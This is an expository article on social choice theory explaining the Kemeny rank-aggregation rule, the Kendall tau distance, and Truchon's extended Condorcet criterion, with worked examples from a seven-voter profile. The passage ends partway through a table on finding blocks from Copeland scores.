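# Kemeny orders and the extension of the Condorcet criterion to full rankings

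## Rankings, pairwise majorities and cycles

The Kemeny rule combines several rankings of the same things into one by selecting the ranking that disagrees with them on the fewest pairs in total. It is named after the mathematician John Kemeny and belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences or judgements into a collective one. Every ranking it selects meets the extended Condorcet criterion, the economist Michel Truchon's requirement that a collective ranking follow the pairwise majorities wherever they are consistent.

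Most voting theory is about choosing a winner, but the task here is to combine several complete rankings into one. Truchon (2004), in *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating*, remarks that few real decisions call for this, and names professional sport as a notable exception, especially judged sports such as diving and figure skating. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, formally distinguish the two tasks. Their choice function returns the winning alternatives, while their preference function returns a ranking, or several if there are ties. A collective ranking has the winner at the top, but knowing only the winner gives no information about how to order the rest.

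### Profiles, margins and majorities

An alternative is one of the things to rank. Each voter submits a ranking, which is a complete order without ties: if x stands above y and y above z, then x stands above z. The string abcde stands for the ranking with a first and e last. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. (Truchon also lets judges place two skaters level, but strict rankings keep the definitions short.)

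The basic quantity is the margin of one alternative over another, which Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, define as

m(x, y) = (number of voters who rank x above y) − (number who rank y above x).

If m(x, y) is positive, x beats y. The majority relation consists of all pairs (x, y) in which x beats y, and the weak majority relation also includes tied pairs. If the number of voters is odd, every margin is odd, so no pair can tie.

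A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other, and a Condorcet loser is one that loses to every other. A profile has at most one of each and may have neither. If the majority relation has no ties or cycles, it ranks all the alternatives. This is called the Condorcet ranking, and a supporter of majority rule seems to have no reason to prefer a different one.

But it often does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the smallest example, with three voters whose rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is a cycle, a chain of majorities that returns to its start. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majorities contradict one another because each is made up of a different pair of voters.

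Every possible majority cycle occurs in some profile. McGarvey proved more generally, in a theorem that Brandt and colleagues cite, that every pattern of margins comes from some profile, provided the margins are all odd or all even. To raise x's margin over y by two without changing any other margin, add one voter who ranks x first, y second and the others after them in some order, and a second voter who ranks the others in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. The two voters agree about x and y and cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for each pair as needed produces any even pattern when starting with no voters, and any odd pattern when starting with one.

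As the number of alternatives grows, a smaller share of the possible majority relations are rankings. With k alternatives there are k(k−1)/2 pairs, and each can go either way, so there are 2 to the power k(k−1)/2 possible majority relations without ties. Only k! of them are rankings, which is 6 out of 8 for three alternatives, 24 out of 64 for four, and 120 out of 1,024 for five. The Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who discovered the cycles, made this count in 1785. These shares are not probabilities, because the majorities will usually form a ranking when voters broadly agree.

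### A profile with seven voters

In this example, seven voters rank five alternatives. Three voters rank them abcde, two rank them cdabe, and two rank them eadbc. Each cell of the table gives the number of voters who prefer the row alternative to the column alternative.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **b** | 0 | – | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **c** | 2 | 2 | – | 5 | 5 |
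| **d** | 2 | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
| **e** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

Alternative a beats b by 7–0 and beats c, d and e by 5–2 each, so it is the Condorcet winner. Alternative e loses to all the others by 5–2 and is the Condorcet loser, even though two voters rank it first, the same number as rank c first. The majorities among b, c and d form a cycle, in which b beats c by 5–2, c beats d by 5–2, and d beats b by 4–3.

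If we strike a and e from the ballots, three voters rank the remaining candidates bcd, two rank them cdb and two rank them dbc. The cycle comes from these rankings, which repeat the three-voter example with unequal weights. A committee that only needs a winner can choose a. If it needs a full ranking, it can place a first and e last, but any order it picks for b, c and d will overrule at least one majority.

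### Borda, Condorcet and Copeland

Systematic study of such problems began in the Paris Academy of Sciences. In June 1770 Jean-Charles de Borda presented a memoir there, which the Academy published in 1784. *On elections by ballot* criticizes the ordinary method, in which each elector names one person and the person with the most votes wins. In Borda's example, 21 electors rank three alternatives: one has ABC, seven have ACB, seven have BCA and six have CBA. A wins the ordinary election with eight votes because the other 13 electors, who all rank A last, split their votes between B and C. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

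His remedy, "election by order of merit", is now called the Borda rule. On each ballot, an alternative receives one point for every alternative ranked below it, and the totals determine the collective ranking. Borda himself gave last place one point instead of none, which adds the same amount to every total. In the example, C gets 26 points, B 21 and A 16, the reverse of the ordinary result. Borda justified raising the points in equal steps by saying that an elector who writes ABC gives no ground for placing B nearer to A than to C. This is an argument from ignorance, since he inferred that the steps are equal only from a lack of evidence that they differ.

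Borda also proved that his points can be calculated from pairwise votes. With three alternatives, a ballot gives its first choice two votes across the pairwise contests, its second choice one and its last choice none. An alternative's points therefore equal the total votes it receives in all its pairwise contests. In the seven-voter profile, adding up each row of the table gives a 22 points, c 14, b and d 13 each, and e 8.

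The Borda ranking thus puts c above b, although five of the seven voters prefer b to c. In their rows, b has five votes against c and c has two against b, but c also has two votes against a, where b has none, and more votes than b against d. Borda's method treats the contests with a and d as evidence about how to rank b and c, and whether the result is objectionable depends on whether they are.

Like Borda, Condorcet started from the pairwise votes in his *Essai* of 1785. But as Barnett explains in *The French Connection*, he used the totals only to decide which alternative wins each pair and then discarded them. He proposed that an alternative that beats every other should win. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the two proposals choose different winners. Three voters rank ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA. C beats A by 13–8, B by 11–10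 and D by 14–7, so C is the Condorcet winner. The Borda points are 44 for B, 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D, so B wins under Borda, mainly because every voter ranks B above D.

A Condorcet winner need not have the highest Borda score, but Brandt and colleagues point out that its score is always above average. Its margins are all positive, whereas the margins of all the alternatives together sum to zero, since each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

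Condorcet knew that his principle gives no answer when there is a cycle, and gave an example with 60 voters, of whom 23 rank the alternatives ABC, 17 BCA, 2 BAC, 10 CAB and 8 CBA. B beats C by 42–18, C beats A by 35–25, and A beats B by 33–27. For three alternatives his instruction is clear: keep the two largest majorities and drop the smallest. Dropping A's win over B leaves the ranking BCA. According to Brandt and colleagues, many modern rules, including Kemeny's, choose the same winner as this instruction whenever there are three alternatives. In the cycle among b, c and d, following the instruction means dropping d's 4–3 win over b, which leaves bcd. With a in front and e behind, the whole ranking is abcde.

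Condorcet's text is much harder to follow for four or more alternatives. In one place he says to delete the propositions with the smallest majorities, one after another, until the contradiction disappears. In his preface he says to begin from the largest majorities instead, and to decide as soon as these yield a result. Barnett notes that Condorcet never gave an example to clarify the deletion step, and quotes the mathematician Isaac Todhunter's complaint that the "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel" in his experience.

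Suppose x beats y by a margin of 9, y beats z by 7, and z beats x by 5, while a fourth alternative w loses to each of them by 3. McGarvey's theorem guarantees that such a profile exists. Intuitively, w belongs last. But someone who deletes the smallest majorities first will delete all three of w's defeats before reaching the cycle, and will end with the ranking xyz and no place for w. Someone who starts with the largest majorities accepts x over y and y over z, then reaches z over x and has no instruction on whether to skip it and continue to w. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, nevertheless argued that Condorcet had found a statistically correct rule for identifying the most likely ranking, and Truchon credits Young with showing that this rule is Kemeny's.

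The Copeland rule is a simpler way to deal with a cycle. It ranks alternatives by the number of others they beat, counting a tie as half. In the seven-voter profile, a scores 4, b, c and d score 2 each, and e scores 0. The rule puts a first and e last, in line with the clear majorities, but leaves b, c and d tied because each beats e and one of its two rivals. Copeland scores ignore the size of a majority, so the 4–3 vote counts as much as the 5–2 votes. Since Borda points depend only on those sizes, regardless of which alternative won, the two rules can rank the same alternatives in opposite orders, as Truchon observes.

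### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two alternatives, no rule can meet all of these conditions: accept every possible profile, always return a ranking (ties allowed), place x above y whenever all voters do, prevent any single voter from dictating the result, and order each pair of alternatives solely by how the voters order that pair. Every rule for producing full rankings, including Kemeny's, therefore violates at least one of them.

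Pairwise majority voting does not always produce a ranking, as the cycles show. The Borda and Copeland rules violate the last condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If one of the three voters with abcde moves e up to third place, giving abecd, no voter has changed their order of b and c, but c loses a Borda point and its 14–13 lead over b becomes a tie at 13. If a second of these voters makes the same change, e now beats both c and d by 4–3. The Copeland score of c falls to 1 while b keeps its 2, so b moves ahead of c, although still no voter has changed their order of the two.

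## Finding the ranking with the smallest total distance

Kemeny started from the whole rankings on the ballots, not from the majorities. In his 1959 article *Mathematics without numbers*, he asked how to find a consensus order when a group of "experts" have ranked the same alternatives. Young and Levenglick describe his plan as turning this into a problem like those of classical statistics. A statistician with seven measurements of one length can summarize them by their median, the value whose total distance to the measurements is smallest. The same method works for rankings once the distance between two rankings is defined.

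### The Kendall tau distance

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives they order oppositely. In the running example, five of the seven voters submit either abcde or cdabe. These two rankings differ on a and c, a and d, b and c, and b and d, and agree on the other six pairs, so their distance is 4. With k alternatives, the distance ranges from 0 for identical rankings to k(k−1)/2 for a ranking and its reverse.

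The distance is named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, who wrote about it in 1938, but *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (Can and Storcken, 2013) traces its use back to Gabriel Cramer in 1750. The paper also lists half a dozen other names for it, including swap distance and bubble-sort distance. These two names refer to a second definition, used in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri, 2012): the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives that turns one ranking into the other. For example, four swaps turn cdabe into abcde, passing through cadbe, acdbe and acbde.

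The two definitions always give the same distance. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so removing t disagreements takes at least t swaps. And t swaps are enough, because whenever two rankings differ, some pair of neighbours in the first is in the opposite order in the second, and swapping them removes one disagreement.

### Why this distance

There are many other ways to measure how much two rankings differ. Kemeny justified his choice by listing conditions that a reasonable measure should meet and stating that only one measure meets them all. He and J. Laurie Snell published the proof in a 1962 book.

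The measure must be a metric, meaning that it is never negative, it is zero only between a ranking and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third ranking never shortens the distance. It must also satisfy a betweenness condition. A ranking s lies between r and t if it keeps every pairwise order on which r and t agree, and in that case the distance from r to s plus the distance from s to t must equal the distance from r to t. For example, bac lies between abc and bca because it keeps b above c, the only pairwise order on which those two agree.

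Neutrality requires that renaming the alternatives not change any distance. Reducibility requires that if two rankings begin or end with the same alternatives in the same order, deleting these shared stretches not change the distance between the rankings. Young and Levenglick describe this condition as a kind of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, the smallest distance between two different rankings is 1, which only fixes the unit.

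Can and Storcken showed that reducibility is unnecessary because the other conditions imply it. Farnoud and colleagues had already managed without it for rankings that contain no ties, and for such rankings the argument is short. By neutrality, swapping the alternatives in places j and j+1 has the same cost whichever alternatives they are. Call this cost c(j). Now reverse three neighbours, from xyz to zyx, where x starts in place j. One route goes through yxz and yzx, and its swaps cost c(j), c(j+1) and c(j). Another goes through xzy and zxy, at a cost of c(j+1), c(j) and c(j+1). Neither route ever undoes a swap, so by betweenness the costs along each must add up to the distance between xyz and zyx:

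2c(j) + c(j+1) = c(j) + 2c(j+1), and therefore c(j) = c(j+1).

Swaps thus cost the same at every place in the ranking, and the choice of unit makes that cost 1. Two rankings that differ on t pairs are t swaps apart along a route without detours, so their distance is t. (Kemeny's own version allows ties, and there the unit is the step from a tie to a strict order. A reversed pair then counts 2, which doubles every distance between strict rankings and affects no comparison.)

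Can and Storcken also checked that none of the remaining conditions is redundant. A measure that gives any two different rankings a distance of 1 meets all of them except betweenness. A measure that double-counts disagreements involving one particular alternative fails only neutrality.

Betweenness is the condition one could most reasonably reject. Farnoud and colleagues take a list of the world's ten best cities to live in and swap either Melbourne and Vienna, in first and second place, or Toronto and Calgary, in fourth and fifth. Both new lists are at distance 1 from the original, but most readers would notice the change at the top much sooner, and Farnoud and colleagues think it should count for more. Kemeny's conditions rule this out. If swapping first and second place added 2 to the distance and swapping second and third added 1, the two routes from xyz to zyx would have lengths 5 and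 4, but betweenness requires them to be equal. Accepting betweenness therefore means treating all parts of a ranking alike. That is reasonable where every place matters, as when a committee ranks all its projects by priority, but less so where nobody reads past the top three.

### From distances to a rule

The total distance of a ranking is the sum of its Kendall tau distances to all the voters' rankings. A Kemeny order is a ranking with the smallest possible total distance, and the Kemeny rule returns every such ranking. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, describes the rule as minimizing the number of swaps needed to make all the ballots equal to the collective ranking.

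For abcde in the running example, the three voters who submitted this ranking contribute 0. The two with cdabe contribute 4 each. The two with eadbc contribute 6 each, because they place e above the other four and d above b and c. The total is 0 + 8 + 12 = 20.

Kemeny's conditions justify the distance between two rankings, but not a particular way to combine the distances to many voters' rankings. Kemeny considered both the plain sum and the sum of squares, by analogy with the median and the mean, and left the choice open. Young and Levenglick found a reason to prefer the plain sum. Suppose a ranking has y directly above x although x beats y. Swapping the two changes only the order of this pair and lowers the total distance by x's margin over y. A Kemeny order therefore never places an alternative directly below one that it beats. A ranking that minimizes the sum of squared distances can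 do so, even when the lower alternative is a Condorcet winner.

### Three ways to score a ranking

Working through the ballots one by one is slow. Saari and Merlin (2000), in *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule*, calculate that with six alternatives and ten voters it would take over a hundred thousand comparisons to score every ranking. They avoid most of this by counting pair by pair. Let N(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x above y. If r has x above y, then exactly N(y, x) voters disagree with r about this pair, so

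total distance of r = sum of N(y, x) over all pairs with x above y in r.

The table of pairwise votes contains all the numbers needed to compute the total distance of a ranking r. If its rows and columns follow the order of r, the total distance is the sum of the cells below the diagonal. The table for the seven voters is already in the order abcde, and those cells add up to 20, so abcde has a total distance of 20.

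The upper half gives the second way to score a ranking r, by its total pairwise support, which is the sum of N(x, y) over all pairs with x above y in r. Every voter takes one side or the other on every pair, so with n voters the distance and the support add up to n × k(k−1)/2. In the example this total is 7 × 10 = 70, and abcde has a support of 50. Since the total is the same for every ranking, the rankings with the smallest distance are also those with the largest support.

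The third way uses only the majorities that a ranking overrules. Take a pair with x above y in r. If x beats y, or the two tie, the number of voters who disagree with r is the smaller of the two counts. If y beats x, it is the larger count, which equals the smaller one plus y's margin over x. Adding this up over all pairs gives an identity that Peters also uses:

total distance of r = (sum over all pairs of the smaller count) + (sum of the margins that r overrules).

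The first sum depends only on the voters, so it is the same for every ranking. Minimizing the total distance is therefore the same as minimizing the total margin of the overruled majorities.

In the running example the smaller counts are 0 for a and b, 3 for b and d, and 2 for each of the other eight pairs, which makes 19. Every Kemeny order puts a Condorcet winner first and a Condorcet loser last, so only the order of b, c and d is open:

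| Order of b, c, d | Majorities overruled | Overruled margin | Total distance | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bcd | d over b | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| cdb | b over c | 3 | 22 | 48 |
| dbc | c over d | 3 | 22 | 48 |
| bdc | d over b, c over d | 4 | 23 | 47 |
| cbd | b over c, d over b | 4 | 23 | 47 |
| dcb | b over c, c over d | 6 | 25 | 45 |

So abcde is the Kemeny order, and we can rule out all 119 other rankings at once. Because of the cycle, every ranking overrules at least one majority. The ranking abcde overrules only the majority for d over b, which has a margin of 1, while all other margins in the profile are at least 3.

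Comparing neighbours is not enough to find the ranking with the smallest total distance. In both acdbe and adbce, each alternative beats the one directly below it, so no single swap of neighbours reduces the total distance. Yet each ranking has a total distance of 22, which is not the minimum.

By the identity, 19 of the 20 disagreements with abcde are unavoidable because the voters disagree among themselves, and the cycle adds only one more. A large total distance is therefore not evidence that the collective ranking is poor. When a Condorcet ranking exists, it overrules no majority, so its total distance equals the first sum, the lowest total possible. Any other ranking overrules at least one majority and has a larger total, so the Condorcet ranking is the only Kemeny order.

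Finally, the third form shows that the Kemeny orders depend only on the margins. If two voters with exactly opposite rankings join the group, they add one disagreement for every pair to the total of every ranking, so the Kemeny orders don't change. Zwicker (2016) points out in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* that the margins are not enough to find the winner under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates an alternative and transfers its ballots.

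### Removing cycles at the lowest cost

We can use the overruled margins to restate the search for a Kemeny order as a problem about arrows. For each pair, we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser and weight it by the margin (a tied pair gets no arrow). If we then write a ranking from left to right, the majorities it overrules are the arrows that point left. Reversing these makes every arrow point right, so no cycle remains.

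The converse also holds. If removing a set of arrows leaves no cycle, then at least one alternative has no remaining arrow pointing to it, since otherwise we could keep following arrows backward until we completed a cycle. We rank that alternative first, remove it, and repeat with the rest. Every remaining arrow then points forward, so the ranking overrules no majority outside the removed set. A Kemeny order therefore corresponds to a minimum-weight set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. Computer scientists call finding such a set the minimum feedback arc set problem. If all margins are equal, the task is to minimize the number of backward arrows, as *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) explains.

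With three alternatives there can be only one cycle, and reversing its weakest arrow, as Condorcet recommended, breaks it with the smallest total margin reversed. With more alternatives, the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal removes every cycle need not contain the weakest arrows. Suppose that z beats x by a margin of 3, w beats x by 5, x beats y by 7, and y beats z, y beats w and z beats w by 9 each. By McGarvey's theorem, some profile has these margins. There are three cycles: x → y → z → x, x → y → w → x, and x → y → z → w → x.

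Condorcet's method, which deletes the smallest majorities first, removes those with margins of 3 and 5, a total of 8, and gives the ranking xyzw. But all three cycles include x's win over y, which has a margin of only 7. Overruling that single majority gives the Kemeny order, yzwx, in which x is last instead of first.

When z's margin over x and w's margin over x are the two smallest in this pattern of majorities, the Kemeny order overrules both only if x's margin over y is larger than the two together. Saari and Merlin omit this last condition in an example with the same pattern and a Condorcet winner added at the top. They conclude that the Kemeny order overrules the two majorities from the assumption that their margins are the smallest.

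### Rankings as corners of a cube

The equivalence of the three forms also has a geometric version. Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, gives each pair of alternatives its own axis. A ranking's coordinate on the axis for x and y is +1 if x ranks above y and −1 if y ranks above x. Each ranking of k alternatives is then a corner of a cube with k(k−1)/2 dimensions.

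If we remove a and e from the seven voters' ballots, we need only three axes: b over c, c over d, and d over b. The ranking bcd is at (1, 1, −1), cdb is at (−1, 1, 1), and dbc is at (1, −1, 1). The other three rankings are at three more corners of the cube. The last two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), represent the two possible cycles, so no voter can be there.

Placing each voter at the corner for their ranking and averaging the seven points gives (3/7, 3/7, 1/7), since each coordinate of the average is a margin divided by the number of voters. The nearest corner is (1, 1, 1), which represents the majority cycle and is about 1.18 away in a straight line. Among the corners that represent rankings, the nearest is bcd at 1.40, followed by cdb and dbc at 1.76. Zwicker proved that, in general, the Kemeny orders are the rankings whose corners are nearest to the voters' average point.

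Comparing squared distances shows why. Two corners differ by 2 on each axis where their rankings disagree and by 0 on the others, so the squared straight-line distance between them is four times the Kendall tau distance. The squared distances from r's corner to the voters' corners therefore add up to four times r's total distance. For any set of n points, the sum of their squared distances from a given point equals n times the squared distance from that point to their average, plus a term for how widely they scatter around the average. The second term does not depend on r, so the ranking whose corner is nearest to the average has the smallest total distance.

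Zwicker was surprised that Kemeny's rule, which other writers had called a median method, is also a kind of mean, based on the mean of the voters' points in the cube. Kemeny's own "mean" is a different rule, which squares the Kendall tau distances themselves.

Saari and Merlin had earlier found a similar description that uses regions of the cube instead of its corners. The region of a ranking contains all average points for which the majorities agree with that ranking. The Kemeny order is the ranking whose region is nearest to the average point, if we measure distance by adding up the differences along the axes. From (3/7, 3/7, 1/7), the region of bcd is 1/7 away, because only the last coordinate has to fall to zero. The regions of cdb and dbc are 3/7 away. These distances are the overruled margins of 1, 3 and 3 from the table, divided by the number of voters, so choosing the nearest region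 is equivalent to the third form of the rule.

Saari and Merlin warn that the straight-line distance to regions leads to different results. The results differ because that distance squares each overruled margin before adding. Minimising it would mean overruling two majorities with margins of 3, whose squares add up to 18, rather than one with a margin of 5, whose square is 25, although the first option goes against more voters in total.

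The corners that belong to rankings also span a solid inside the cube. According to *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026), two rankings can be a profile's only Kemeny orders if and only if an edge of this solid joins their corners. For three alternatives, an edge joins every pair of rankings except a ranking and its reverse. A ranking and its reverse can't be the only two Kemeny orders because their total distances always add up to n × k(k−1)/2. If both have the smallest possible total, that total is half of this sum. Any ranking with a larger total would then have a reverse with a smaller one, which is impossible, so all the rankings must tie.

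## Ordering the alternatives where majorities are consistent: Truchon's criterion

The usual Condorcet criterion requires only that a collective ranking put the Condorcet winner first, if there is one. The earlier profile, in which x, y and z form a cycle and w loses to each of them, has no Condorcet winner, so even a ranking with w at the top meets the criterion. Some rules also guarantee the Condorcet ranking whenever it exists, but none exists here because of the cycle. The cycle is no reason to doubt that w belongs last, though, since w is not part of it and loses to every other alternative.

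For such cases, Truchon (1998) proposed an extended Condorcet criterion in *An Extension of the Concordet Criterion and Kemeny Orders*. If a majority consistently ranks one alternative ahead of another, meaning that no majority cycle includes both, the collective ranking should do the same. In the example, w must therefore come last, while the order of x, y and z stays open. Truchon restated the criterion, with proofs, in the 2004 figure-skating paper.

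### Dividing the alternatives into blocks

The formal version uses ordered divisions of the alternatives. A Condorcet partition divides them into blocks X₁, X₂, …, Xₚ such that every member of an earlier block beats every member of a later one:

m(s, t) > 0 whenever s is in an earlier block than t.

A collective ranking meets the extended Condorcet criterion if, for every Condorcet partition of the profile, it places all members of earlier blocks above all members of later ones. If a rule returns several rankings, each must do so. A single block containing all the alternatives also counts as a Condorcet partition, but it doesn't restrict the ranking.

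Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, state the criterion with only two blocks, which is equivalent to the version that allows more. If we cut a longer partition after any of its blocks, everything before the cut beats everything after it, so the two parts form a Condorcet partition. Any two alternatives in different blocks have such a cut between them, so the two-block criterion puts them in the right order. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, attribute the two-block version to Condorcet and the longer one to Truchon.

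The criterion restricts the ranking most when the partition has as many blocks as possible, but cycles limit how finely we can divide the alternatives. If x beats or ties y, then y cannot be in an earlier block than x, because y would then have to beat x. So the block number never falls along a chain of wins and ties. On a cycle it must return to its starting value, so it cannot rise either. All the alternatives on a cycle of the weak majority relation therefore share a block in every Condorcet partition. This includes any two tied alternatives, since they form a cycle by themselves.

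Alternatives have to share a block only when chains of wins and ties lead from each to the other. To show this, we group alternatives that are linked in this way and leave any alternative with no such partner on its own. If x and y are in different groups, they cannot tie, so one beats the other, say x beats y. Then every member of x's group beats every member of y's group. Otherwise some y′ in y's group would beat or tie some x′ in x's group, and chains would lead from x to y, then to y′, x′ and back to x, which would make the two groups one. For the same reason, the groups cannot beat one another in a circle, so we can rank them from best to worst. They are then the blocks of a Condorcet partition, and no other Condorcet partition is finer, since none can split a group.

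Each block of this finest partition is either a single alternative or, as Truchon describes it, a weak-majority cycle of maximal length. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026) defines the criterion directly through these blocks, which graph theorists call strongly connected components. Every other Condorcet partition merges neighbouring blocks of the finest one, so a ranking that follows the finest partition meets the whole criterion.

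In the profile with seven voters, a beats every other alternative, e loses to every other alternative, and b, c and d form a cycle, so the finest partition is {a}, {b, c, d}, {e}. Of the 120 possible rankings of the five alternatives, only the six that start with a and end with e meet the criterion.

If the majority relation is a ranking without ties, every block has one member and the criterion requires the Condorcet ranking. In general, the first block of the finest partition is the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. The Smith criterion, which *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) considers alongside Truchon's, requires only that the winner come from this set. Truchon's criterion extends this requirement to the whole ranking. If we remove the first block, the second is the Smith set of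 the remaining alternatives, and so on to the last.

The decomposition is older than the criterion. Truchon credits the statistician I. J. Good (1971) and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz (1972) with proposing that a group should choose from the first block. Jean-François Laslier later proved that the finest partition is unique when there are no ties. Saari and Merlin, who called the blocks "layers", used them to study Kemeny orders. Most of these authors excluded ties, and Truchon found none who had explicitly used the partition to construct a Kemeny order of all the alternatives.

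### Why every Kemeny order follows the blocks

In a Kemeny order, each alternative beats or ties the one directly below it, since otherwise swapping the two would lower the total distance. This condition is enough to prove the criterion. Suppose a ranking places t above s although s belongs to an earlier block. Going down the ranking from t to s, the block number must drop at some step, where some v stands directly below some u from a later block. By the definition of a Condorcet partition, v beats u, so swapping them lowers the total distance, and the ranking is not a Kemeny order.

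For example, the ranking cdabe puts c and d, from the second block, above a, from the first. The block number drops between d and a, and since a beats d by 5–2, swapping them lowers the total distance by 3, from 28 to 25. Swapping c and a then lowers it by another 3 and gives acdbe, which follows the blocks.

Truchon derives the contradiction from a cycle. From t down to s, each alternative beats or ties the next, and s beats t, so these alternatives form a cycle and must all be in the same block. Truchon writes this chain with strict majorities, although the neighbour condition also permits ties. The proof still works because cycles that include ties also stay within one block.

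Both proofs use only the neighbour condition, so every ranking that satisfies it meets the criterion, even if the ranking is not a Kemeny order. Dwork and colleagues call such rankings locally Kemeny optimal and give a quick way to turn any ranking into one. They add the alternatives one at a time, in their existing order, to the bottom of a new list, and move each one up for as long as it beats the alternative directly above it.

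When we apply the method to the Borda ranking of the seven-voter profile, the result depends on how we break a tie. The Borda ranking puts a first, then c, then b and d tied, then e. If we break the tie in favour of b, we start with acbde. When b enters the new list, it moves up past c, which it beats by 5–2, and stops below a. Nothing else moves, so the result is the Kemeny order abcde. If we break the tie in favour of d, we start with acdbe, which the method leaves unchanged because no swap of neighbours improves it. Both results follow the blocks, but acdbe is not a Kemeny order.

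Dwork and colleagues wanted the criterion as a defence against spam when merging results from several search engines. They assumed that most engines would order any two pages as human evaluators would. A page that tricks fewer than half of the engines then loses the majority vote against every good page. If every good page beats every spam page, the spam falls into later blocks, and every ranking that meets the criterion puts it below the good pages. If a page tricks a majority of the engines, the criterion doesn't help, because the majorities are wrong.

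Another rule with the neighbour property is ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. It goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts a chain of majorities already accepted. Condorcet left open what to do when a majority contradicts larger ones already accepted; ranked pairs skips it and continues. Suppose the rule skips y's win over x. Then accepted majorities lead from x to y through at least one other alternative, which must stand between x and y in the final ranking. So no alternative can end up directly below one that it beats. Okumura (2023), in *Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules*, proves in a different way that ranked pairs meets the extended criterion. The proof also covers Markus Schulze's method, which compares two alternatives by the strongest chains of majorities between them, where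 a chain is as strong as its weakest majority.

### Solving each block separately

The criterion also makes a Kemeny order easier to find. Given any Condorcet partition, we can remove all other alternatives from the ballots to find a Kemeny order for each block, then join these orders in the sequence of the blocks. Truchon proved that the result is a Kemeny order of all the alternatives.

To see why, split the total distance of a ranking r into the contributions of individual pairs. The pairs inside a block Xᵢ contribute the total distance of r's ordering of that block, which is at least the smallest possible total for the block. Call this minimum dᵢ. A pair from two different blocks contributes at least the smaller of its two vote counts, and contributes exactly that number if r follows the majority. So for every ranking r,

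total distance of r ≥ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₚ + (sum of the smaller counts over all pairs from different blocks).

The joined ranking reaches this lower bound because its order within each block has the smallest possible distance and it follows every majority between blocks. It is therefore a Kemeny order.

In the seven-voter profile, the order bcd gives the minimum for {b, c, d}, which is 8. The blocks {a} and {e} contribute 0 because they contain no pairs. Seven pairs consist of alternatives from different blocks. Their smaller counts are 0 for the pair {a, b} and 2 for each of the other six, for a sum of 12. The total is 8 + 12 = 20, the distance of abcde.

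Every majority between blocks has a positive margin, so a ranking that overrules any of them exceeds the bound. A ranking also exceeds it if its order within some block is not a Kemeny order of that block. Every Kemeny order is therefore a join of Kemeny orders of the blocks, so solving the blocks separately misses none of them. If there are two blocks, one with three Kemeny orders and the other with two, the whole profile has six. *Heuristic for Diverse Kemeny Rank Aggregation based on Quantum Annealing* (2023) looks for several different Kemeny orders, and divides the alternatives by the weak majority relation for this reason.

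With 12 alternatives in four blocks of three, there are 24 short orders to check instead of 479,001,600 full rankings. The amount of work depends mostly on the size of the largest block. In the women's short program at the 2002 Olympics, the largest block contained six of the 27 skaters. *Approximate Condorcet Partitioning* (Akbari and Escobedo, 2023) extends the approach to large-scale problems.

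Saari and Merlin had earlier proved a related result for the finest partition, that removing an alternative from one block does not change the order within another. Kemeny's rule violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, but by this result it satisfies a limited form of independence. When one of the three voters who rank abcde moves e up to third place, c loses its Borda lead over b. But e still loses to every other alternative, so the blocks stay the same, and therefore so does the Kemeny order of b, c and d.

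If a second voter makes the same change, e beats c and d by 4–3 and joins the block containing b, c and d, so the guarantee no longer applies. The Kemeny order becomes abecd, which happens to keep b, c and d in the same order.

### Finding the blocks from Copeland scores

We can find the blocks without searching for cycles, because the Copeland ranking, which orders alternatives by how many others each one beats, always places earlier blocks above later ones. Suppose s is in an earlier block than t, and let L be the number of alternatives in the blocks after s's block. Since s beats all of these, its score is at least L. Since t is one of these L alternatives and loses to every member of s's block and of any earlier block, it can beat only the other L − 1. Its score is at most L − 1, so s ranks above t.

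Each block is therefore a consecutive stretch of the Copeland ranking, and we only have to find where each stretch ends. Truchon's procedure starts with the top alternative. If it beats all those below it, it is a block by itself. Otherwise, we extend the stretch downward until all its members beat everything below the stretch. We then repeat this with the next alternative. Alternatives with equal scores can be listed in any order, since they always belong to the same block.

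We can also find the boundaries by adding up the scores. With k alternatives in total, the first j of them play j(j−1)/2 contests among themselves, and each contest gives out one point. From the k − j alternatives below, each can gain at most k − j further points. The sum of the first j scores is therefore at most

j(j−1)/2 + j(k−j),

and it equals this maximum only if every one of the first j beats every alternative below. A block ends wherever the sum reaches the maximum. For the seven voters, the scores are 4 for a, 2 each for b, c and d, and 0 for e:

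| Alternatives counted | Sum of their scores | Maximum | Does a block end here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | yes |
| a, b | 6 | 7 | no |
| a, b, c | 8 | 9 | no |
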